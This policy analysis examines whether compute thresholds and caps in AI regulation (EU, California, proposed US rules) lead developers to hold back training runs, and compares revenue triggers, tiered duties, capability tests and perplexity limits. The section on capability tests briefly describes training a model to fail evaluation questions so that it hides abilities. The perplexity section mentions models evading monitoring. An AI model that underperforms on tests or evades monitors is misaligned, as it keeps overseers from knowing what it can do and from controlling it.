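Some developers probably have a reason to hold back compute, but only if they want a run slightly above the threshold. If compliance costs $2 million and 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million, this applies to runs up to about 1.7 times the EU's threshold. Companies building the most advanced models want far larger runs. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below California's threshold, but serving costs and a chip shortage explain this better than the law does.

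A developer that stays under a threshold keeps its chips but cannot save the unused chip time for later. For example, a training run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100 chips about 40 days at half of peak speed. Cutting the run to 10^25 FLOP frees the chips for about 16 of those days. The developer can use that time for experiments, another model or customers, or leave the chips idle, but a larger run next year will still need chip time from next year.

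The developer keeps its chips, its staff and the $7 million it didn't spend. It may be reluctant to move the chips back to training if they are earning money elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises research showing that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Chips that a developer takes out of a training run are therefore unlikely to sit idle.

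A developer could instead rent chips from others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the top companies may take a much larger share within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. They would then find it harder to expand suddenly, because the industry would have to build more chips first.

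Outsiders can rarely see how a company divides its chips among training, research and serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers publish this division and gives a snapshot of how it divides its own chips. With regular figures from several companies, outsiders would be able to tell whether any of them had enough chips for much larger training runs than it was carrying out.

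How quickly a developer could use its reserve depends on the size of the gap. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, a developer that resumes larger runs catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it continues at its old rate and never recovers the lost time. Actual progress would fall between the two, partly because developers learn from experience. A 10^28 FLOP run would go better for a company that had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier.

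A developer could go from 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with almost no new experience, using the same cluster, in less than six weeks. Going to 10^27 would require a much larger cluster, plus about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data if the developer increased both equally. A threshold with modest duties mostly creates small gaps like the first, which developers can close quickly but gain little capability by closing.

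Developers also have little reason to close their gaps all at once. Each trains new models on its own schedule, and their customers, budgets and rivals change at different times. Even if several mid-sized companies moved together, companies already training far above the threshold would still have better models. Competition would increase just behind the frontier, without a sudden advance in the best models.

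### Triggers and caps

A developer can cross the compute thresholds in the EU and California at any time by taking on the extra duties they trigger, whereas a cap would forbid larger runs altogether.

A threshold that only triggers compliance duties limits how much capability is stored up below it, because a developer will not hold back capability worth much more to it than compliance would cost. If compliance costs $2 million and a larger model would bring in an extra $5 million after compute costs, the developer trains the larger model and accepts the duties.

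The limit also applies over time. Suppose a developer wants to use 10^25 FLOP today and its preferred run grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend for leading models. After about four months it would prefer 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Staying at the EU's threshold would then no longer be worthwhile, and the developer would cross it even if the law had not changed. If its preferred run only doubled each year, this would take about nine months.

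Under a cap, the developer has no such option, and the gap keeps growing. After two years of growth at 4.5 times a year, it would want a run about 20 times the cap. AI Impacts calls a cap on training compute the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang, but it expects rapid progress later only if the cap suddenly ends or developers evade it, and they can then catch up.

No law in force caps training compute. The closest current proposal is voluntary. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist wants each laboratory to commit to limits it will not cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a particular milestone. A developer that kept such a commitment could not cross a limit just by completing more paperwork.

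### How long the missing capability stays missing

Better methods eventually let a smaller run match the larger one that a developer gave up. If the developer cut its run by a factor of r and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, this takes

t = ln r / ln g years

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the gains offset a cut from 1.7 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP in ln 1.7 / ln 6 ≈ 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months. They offset a tenfold cut in about 15 months.

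The second column of the table shows how long the frontier takes to advance by the size of the gap. On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, multiplying compute by r adds 0.168 × ln r to a model's score, and the frontier rises by 0.55 a year.

| Run cut by a factor of | Equivalent frontier progress | Recovery at g = 3 | Recovery at g = 6 | Recovery at g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.0 months | 2.9 months | 1.8 months | 1.4 months |
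| 1.7 | 1.9 months | 5.8 months | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 10 | 8.4 months | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| 30 | 12 months | 37 months | 23 months | 19 months |

If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the top of MIRI's range, the developer would recover from even a tenfold cut in compute in less than seven months. The bottom of Ho and colleagues' range is no improvement at all, in which case the developer would never recover the lost capability without more compute.

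Recovery here means matching the model the developer originally gave up, not catching up with rivals, who can use the better methods too. A rival that uses the same methods on a run 1.7 times as large keeps its lead of about two months for as long as that ratio holds.

### Steady gains and sudden jumps

Efficiency gains appear in smaller models as soon as developers use them, so a threshold does not hold them back until the law changes. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the effective compute of the best run below a fixed threshold rises by about 16% a month. Progress looks less smooth than that because it shows up in individual releases.

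A jump in capability would require a sudden change, such as the repeal of a threshold. President Trump repealed the American threshold in January 2025, but Epoch's data show no cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP beforehand, so there was almost no stored-up capability to release.

Raising a threshold could lead some developers to train larger models and others to train smaller ones. If the European Commission raised its figure from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a company that had cut its run from 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP could return to the size it wanted. But a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would now have a reason to trim it below the new threshold to avoid the duties.

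One large discovery could also cause a jump, with or without a threshold. If researchers found a method that made training ten times as efficient, a developer's next 10^25 FLOP run could match an older run of 10^26, and regulators would get no warning from the size of the run. *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing, argues that such leaps have been rare because researchers have made each breakthrough about as soon as the available chips allowed, and developers then had to wait for more hardware to go much further.

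### Research that pays off in larger runs

There is a better case for worrying about the methods that developers find while they stay below a threshold. A company that can't or won't increase its compute has more reason to improve its methods, and it can use those improvements if it later trains a much larger model.

For most methods, staying under a threshold stores up less capability than it seems to. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, a more efficient method shifts the whole curve relating compute to capability. Suppose a company makes its methods ten times more efficient while it stays at 10^25 FLOP, then trains a model with 10^26. The new model has 100 times the effective compute of the company's original one. But the last model at 10^25 already had the tenfold gain from better methods, so crossing the threshold adds only the other factor of ten.

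Methods that work better at larger scales would give a developer an extra gain when it scales up. If the method in Davidson's invented example kept gaining at the same rate, a developer moving from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP would gain a factor of 100 from compute and a further factor of 1.7 from the method. With five such methods, the extra factor would be about 13, or roughly nine months of frontier progress.

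This would be a real overhang of methods, since nobody could get the extra benefit below the threshold. But a developer would first have to find the methods, and a method that helps only in large runs may look useless in small ones. Some methods that do well in small tests may also fail at larger scale.

Small experiments can still produce important methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues innovations used in prominent open models and examines which of them researchers could have developed under compute caps. It estimates that FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a language model, took about 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP to develop, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

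But it is less clear that a threshold speeds up this research. AI Impacts doubts that staff and money move easily from building larger models to finding better algorithms, and asks why a company would have neglected useful algorithms in the first place. A rule that cut total investment in compute could slow algorithmic progress, as in the model from Whitfill and colleagues, but a limit on single runs would not necessarily do so.

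Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times his estimate for the first Fable 5 model. If better methods added a further factor of three, the run's effective compute would be 15 times that of the earlier model, equivalent to about ten months of ordinary frontier progress. Anthropic didn't hold that compute back because of a threshold, but a company leaving a strict cap could make a similar jump by combining better methods with larger scale.

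### A reporting threshold with a small cost

Suppose a law requires only a short report on any run above 10^26 FLOP, and the report costs as little as the Commerce Department estimated for Executive Order 14110. Then only developers whose runs would otherwise exceed the threshold by less than about 3% have a reason to cut back.

If the government repealed this law, the affected companies could make their next models 3% larger. Efficiency gains would provide the same improvement in about six days. No jump would be visible, even if every company acted on the day of the repeal.

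The EU's duties cost more to meet, so staying under its threshold could hold back more capability. If the duties were repealed, a developer at the top of the range, which wanted to use 1.7 times the threshold compute, would gain about two months of frontier progress. Most affected developers would gain less, and none would be among the leaders.

### A strict cap far below what leaders can afford

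Suppose that governments forbid all runs above 10^25 FLOP, while the leading companies would each like to use 3 × 10^26, or 30 times the limit. If compute costs $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, each company loses about $730 million on a single model, after subtracting what it saves on compute.

A company would have a strong incentive to evade this cap, move abroad or campaign against it. A company that evaded it would gain about a year of frontier progress over those that complied. AI Impacts notes that monitoring is easier when a limit applies only to very large runs, but becomes harder as the total supply of compute grows.

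It is reasonable to worry that a cap stores up capability, because developers have the money and can keep buying chips for research and customers, so they could begin larger runs soon after the cap ended. If governments instead raised the cap in small steps, developers could use only a little more compute at a time. If governments never raised the cap and could enforce it, developers could never use their extra chips for larger runs.

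If a cap held everyone's training runs at 10^25 FLOP, companies that started with much less compute than the leaders could catch up. More companies might then be ready to expand when the cap ended, and competition could push them all to do so quickly.

### A cap lifted after five years

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP, the size the leading companies would choose at the time anyway, and remove the cap five years later. Without the cap, runs growing 4.5 times a year would have become about 1,800 times as large by then. If developers could make up the whole difference at once, the jump would equal about 2.3 years of frontier progress.

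They probably couldn't do so at once. A run that large would cost about $185 billion at $10 million per 10^25 FLOP. At Belrose's rate of hardware improvement, the cost would fall to $46 billion after five years. A developer willing to spend $3 billion could then afford a run 120 times the old cap, equal to about a year and a half of frontier progress. Finishing that run in 90 days would take computing power equal to about 3 million H100s at half of peak speed, so the jump would take months even if the developer had prepared for it.

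Efficiency would have kept improving under the cap. Five years of sixfold annual gains would multiply effective compute by almost 7,800 and add about 1.5 points on Ho and colleagues' scale. The $3 billion run would add another 0.8, for a total of 2.3 points, compared with about 2.75 if the frontier had kept rising at its usual rate. The companies would still be about ten months behind where they would have been without the cap.

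The thought experiment in AI Impacts' search for historical examples is a more extreme case, a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. If researchers somehow kept improving their methods without using them, both factors would be available when the ban ended, and capabilities could jump by the full five years of progress. A compute threshold, or even a cap, still lets developers use better methods in smaller models.

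Bans also rarely end completely and suddenly. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later, and AI Impacts reports that the rules are still tighter than before the ban. The groups that win a ban usually remain to defend it, while the industry may lose money, talent and influence.

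The first American compute threshold lasted less than 15 months because it was set by executive order, which a new president could revoke without Congress. A strict cap with an equally weak legal basis could end just as suddenly, so companies under it would have reason to keep chips and plans ready in case it was lifted.

Whether the jump would make AI more dangerous depends on how fast it came. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that the harm would come from having less time to study models of intermediate ability. If developers packed a year and a half of progress into six months, researchers would lose a year. But they would have had five years to prepare with weaker models, which might or might not be worth more than the lost year.

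## Threshold designs that weaken the incentive to stay below

A compute threshold that only triggers duties probably holds back little capability, but lawmakers could make it hold back even less. They could move the threshold, phase in the duties, or measure something other than compute. Companies would then have a new quantity to keep low, and how they do so might cause more harm than training a slightly smaller model. The calculations below again assume that 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million and compliance costs $2 million, unless stated otherwise.

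### A lower threshold for large developers

In a framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that they follow their safety framework, and engage an independent evaluator. The framework also offers several ways for a government agency to block or deter dangerous models.

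For a large company, lowering the threshold makes avoidance much more expensive. Suppose a company wants to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Trimming the run below California's threshold would cost it about $0.5 million, which is less than it saves on compliance. Trimming the run below 10^25 FLOP would cost about $164 million. The company would also have to keep all its other models below 10^25, because one larger model is enough to meet the compute test.

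The duties Anthropic proposes would cost more than California's, so developers would have reason to trim a wider range of runs to stay below the threshold. But even if the duties cost $10 million, only developers that wanted less than about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would cut back. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP might also remain, since Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. A company already meeting the federal requirements would have little more to do when it crossed California's threshold, so it would have less reason to stop just below it.

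David Sacks objects that 10^25 is too low. In October 2026 he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he also argues safety rules would help large, established companies compete, because they can absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers.

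The June framework already exempts small firms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply only to companies that meet the revenue or spending test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. If the bill keeps those tests, Sacks is right only in that more companies will reach $500 million as the industry grows. Even $10 million in compliance costs would be 2% of AI revenue for a company at that threshold.

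His objection would be much stronger without a size test. A $2 million compliance cost adds 2% to the compute cost of a run at 10^26 FLOP, but 20% at 10^25 FLOP.

### Triggers based on revenue or research spending

Adding a developer-size test to a compute threshold removes the jump in cost for small developers, who are the most likely to want a run only slightly above 10^25 FLOP. Large developers still face the jump, but most of them want far larger runs, so the combination should leave little latent capability.

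However, a small company could train a very capable model without taking on the duties. At $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, a tenth of the spending threshold Anthropic proposed. A test based only on revenue would also miss a company that had raised billions from investors but was not yet selling anything. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would catch some of these companies.

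Companies might then keep their revenue or spending just below the threshold. Spanish firms clustered just below a revenue threshold, partly by hiding sales. "AI-derived" revenue is more open to judgement than total revenue, because a company that includes AI in an office software subscription decides how much of the price to attribute to it. A company could also turn down sales. If the duties cost $5 million a year and it earns 40 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, it could give up as much as $12.5 million of revenue to avoid them. That would matter only to companies that would otherwise exceed the $500 million limit by 2.5% or less, and a company whose revenue triples every year would probably go from below that range to above it in a single year.

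A threshold based on AI research spending is riskier because a company near $1 billion could avoid the duties by cutting safety research, unless the law excluded that research from the total.

### Duties that rise in steps

Lawmakers can also split one large jump in compliance costs into several smaller ones. A US House discussion draft does this by setting tiers based on revenue. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, frontier model developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and those above $500 million would have further duties.

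The same could be done with compute. Suppose the EU replaced its single jump of $2 million with four jumps of $0.5 million.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Runs that developers would trim to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 1 to 1.33 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2 to 2.46 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 4 to 4.65 × 10^25 |
| 8 × 10^25 | 8 to 8.9 × 10^25 |

With a single jump, the most affected developer cuts its run from 1.7 × 10^25 to 10^25 and loses about two months of frontier progress. With four jumps, the worst loss is about one month. If developers' preferred run sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 40% more developers trim their runs under four jumps, but the total capability they hold back falls by about 40%. Researchers would find the four small clusters even harder to detect than the single larger one.

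Taken further, this approach turns the notch into a kink. When Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax schedule with kinks, the clusters at the old notches disappeared. If AI duties cost 5% of spending on compute above 10^25 FLOP, only developers that wanted to use between 1 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would stop at the threshold. But everyone above it would train slightly smaller models, including the leaders, who would otherwise ignore the threshold. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $15 million more. Many duties, such as having a safety framework, are also hard to scale this way because a company either meets them or doesn't.

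Another way to shrink the jump in requirements at the threshold is to require more of companies below it. The baseline standards that the Governor of California presented in November would do this. A company has no reason to stay below the threshold to avoid work it has to do anyway.

### A threshold that moves

Anthropic wants a government agency to review the tests that determine which developers are covered at least once a year. Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and lawmakers want to keep catching the same capabilities, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. If they want to single out the leading developers, whose training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, it would have to rise to about 4.5 × 10^25 after one year and 2 × 10^26 after two.

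A falling threshold soon ends bunching by the developers it first affected. A developer that had cut its run from 1.7 × 10^25 to 10^25 would lose $24 million by cutting it again to 1.7 × 10^24, so it would accept the duties instead. But smaller developers would now be near the threshold, and compliance would cost them more than their entire training run. Those that wanted runs of up to 2.9 times the new threshold would cut them to that level.

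If a threshold rises over time, companies might bunch their training runs just after each increase. A developer that expects an increase next month could delay a large run until then, and if several did so, their models would arrive at about the same time. This is one of the few ways a threshold could cause a sudden release of capability, but the release would be small because developers lose revenue while they wait. A developer that earns $5 million a month from a new model would wait no more than about 12 days to save $2 million.

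### A simulation of fixed and adaptive rules

If a regulator moves a threshold, companies may adjust to stay just below the new one. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) examines this possibility with a computer simulation, so its results come from simulated firms rather than data on real ones.

In each run, 80 firms choose among seven strategies over 240 periods. The strategies range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable, and they also copy profitable competitors. The law limits each firm's level of risky conduct, which regulators can measure only imperfectly. The study compares five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each, and counts the firms that end up in a narrow band just inside the legal limit.

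The table's second column counts firms by their true conduct, and the third counts them by the regulator's measure. The difference between the columns resembles the one between a real response and a reporting response, but it comes from measurement error rather than false reports.

| Regulation | True conduct just inside the limit | Measured conduct just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
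|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 28.1% | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 41.1% | 40.3% | 0.202 |
| Clear, adjusted when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 39.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear, adjusted by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 37.5% | 0.183 |
| Clear and adjusted, with measures against gaming | 38.0% | 37.3% | 0.177 |

Making a fixed rule clearer led more firms to move close to the limit, and harm increased. Adjusting the limit reduced harm a little but barely changed the clustering. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better, but it changed its rules about 13 times as much as the ordinary adaptive regulator, which would make it hard for companies to plan.

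The measures against gaming were a random element in audits and a check that responded to actual harm, even when a firm was formally within the limit. The expected number of audits did not change. In a smaller set of runs, removing the check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. With a third more audits but neither measure, harm was 0.196.

These results depend on the numbers He chose. An aggressive strategy close to the limit does nearly three times as much harm as ordinary compliance but costs a firm less than a third as much, so firms unsurprisingly drift towards it. The simulated firms also get 240 chances to learn, whereas an AI developer may be near a given threshold for only one generation of models. The simulation shows that frequent adjustment need not reduce bunching, but its percentages are not forecasts for AI.

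### Power to designate models below the threshold

The European Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, so staying below it does not guarantee an exemption. He's check on actual harm has a similar effect. Fewer developers therefore have a reason to limit their training runs.

Developers might respond by staying further below the threshold. Suppose they believe that the Commission will designate any model above 8 × 10^24 FLOP and leave smaller ones alone. A developer that wants to use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have trimmed its run to 10^25 if that were enough to avoid the duties, but it would lose $2.4 million by cutting to 8 × 10^24, so it accepts the duties. A developer that wants 1.05 × 10^25 loses only about $0.4 million by dropping to 8 × 10^24, so it cuts its run further than it would have without the designation power. The Commission can prevent this by basing designations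 on what models can do instead of how close they are to the threshold.

Providers can also game the criteria for designation. For example, a provider could stop at 9,900 registered business users in the EU, just below the AI Act's threshold for high reach, or register a group of related companies as one customer to keep the count down.

### Capability tests

Anthropic says the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on capabilities. Crossing it could raise a developer's costs as sharply as crossing a compute threshold, but the developer could not avoid the increase by replacing compute with better methods. If testing showed that a smaller model had dangerous abilities, its developer would have the same duties as if the model were larger.

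A threshold based on test scores would give companies a reason to keep those scores low. If a developer does this by removing a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons, the rule has worked. But a developer could also train a model to fail the specific questions in the test, or test it with too little time and too few tools to show what it can do. The hidden ability would be easier to unlock than under a compute threshold, because the model would already exist and a user might only need a little fine-tuning or a larger computing budget to bring it out.

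A model can't be tested until it exists, so lawmakers could use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which duties apply. A developer just above the compute threshold would then face only the cost of the test, unless its model turned out to be dangerous.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would measure how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. For each token in a test text, P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

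loss = average of −ln P

perplexity = e^loss

Lower values are better. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, roughly as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (November 2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable.

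A loss limit, unlike a compute threshold, accounts for better pretraining methods. More compute and better methods both reduce loss, so a developer couldn't use either to build a better predictor within the limit. But because the proposal is a cap, the gap between the models a developer trains and those it could train would keep growing.

Leading developers could reach such a limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) says that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at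 the recent one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden acceleration could be a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. First, loss doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A loss limit could therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

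Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse with almost no effort. For example, it could add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to give that token half the probability in every prediction. This would raise the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a model with a loss of 0.70 would score 1.39, far worse than GPT-3.5's 0.99. Anyone could recover the original predictions by ignoring the extra token.

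The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because it can teach models to behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

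Losses are also difficult to compare between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62, so only the second model appears to have fallen below a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would solve this problem, but not the others.

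The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports a loss limit but prefers other ways of slowing AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think a third party could easily make a shared test text and that competent auditors would catch obvious tricks. But they also expect unclear cases, such as a company training its models to predict several tokens at once.

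They worry more about overhang, because researchers would keep discovering pretraining methods that nobody could fully use. A company could catch up quickly if it broke the limit or the limit ended, and other groups might steal the methods in the meantime. The overhang would be somewhat smaller than under a cap on all capabilities, because reinforcement learning could continue. But today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build still smarter models despite the limit.

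Larsen and colleagues still think the time gained would be worthwhile. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay, and developers might never use up the overhang if the limit stayed in place or rose gradually. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into new pretraining methods. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those additions would make it harder for companies to compensate for a loss limit through reinforcement learning, but regulators would have several more quantities to measure and protect from manipulation.

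### The case for a simple fixed number

A company can plan around a fixed threshold because it knows before reserving chips whether a run will bring extra duties, and it can show investors and customers the same calculation. If the regulator has a broad designation power or the threshold changes every year, the company might pay for a large run without knowing which rules will apply to the finished model. Anthropic supports annual review but also wants safeguards against overbroad agency discretion.

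A single number is also cheap to administer. Most developers can tell from a rough estimate, without hiring a lawyer, that they are far below 10^25 FLOP, which protects small companies and universities. Capability tests would require more developers to pay for evaluations just to show that the law did not apply to them.

The more complex designs also need institutions that barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI framework for specifying how federal law would override state law in far more detail than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the bodies that would assess companies. If a legislature replaced an imperfect compute threshold with a capability test before anyone had agreed on how to run the test, the new threshold would be undefined.

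Those advantages have to outweigh only the small amount of capability that a fixed threshold holds back, so bunching alone is a weak reason to give up a simple number. A stronger reason is that efficiency gains let more capable models stay below the threshold each year, but lawmakers can respond by revising the number on a published schedule, with enough notice for companies to plan their next training run.
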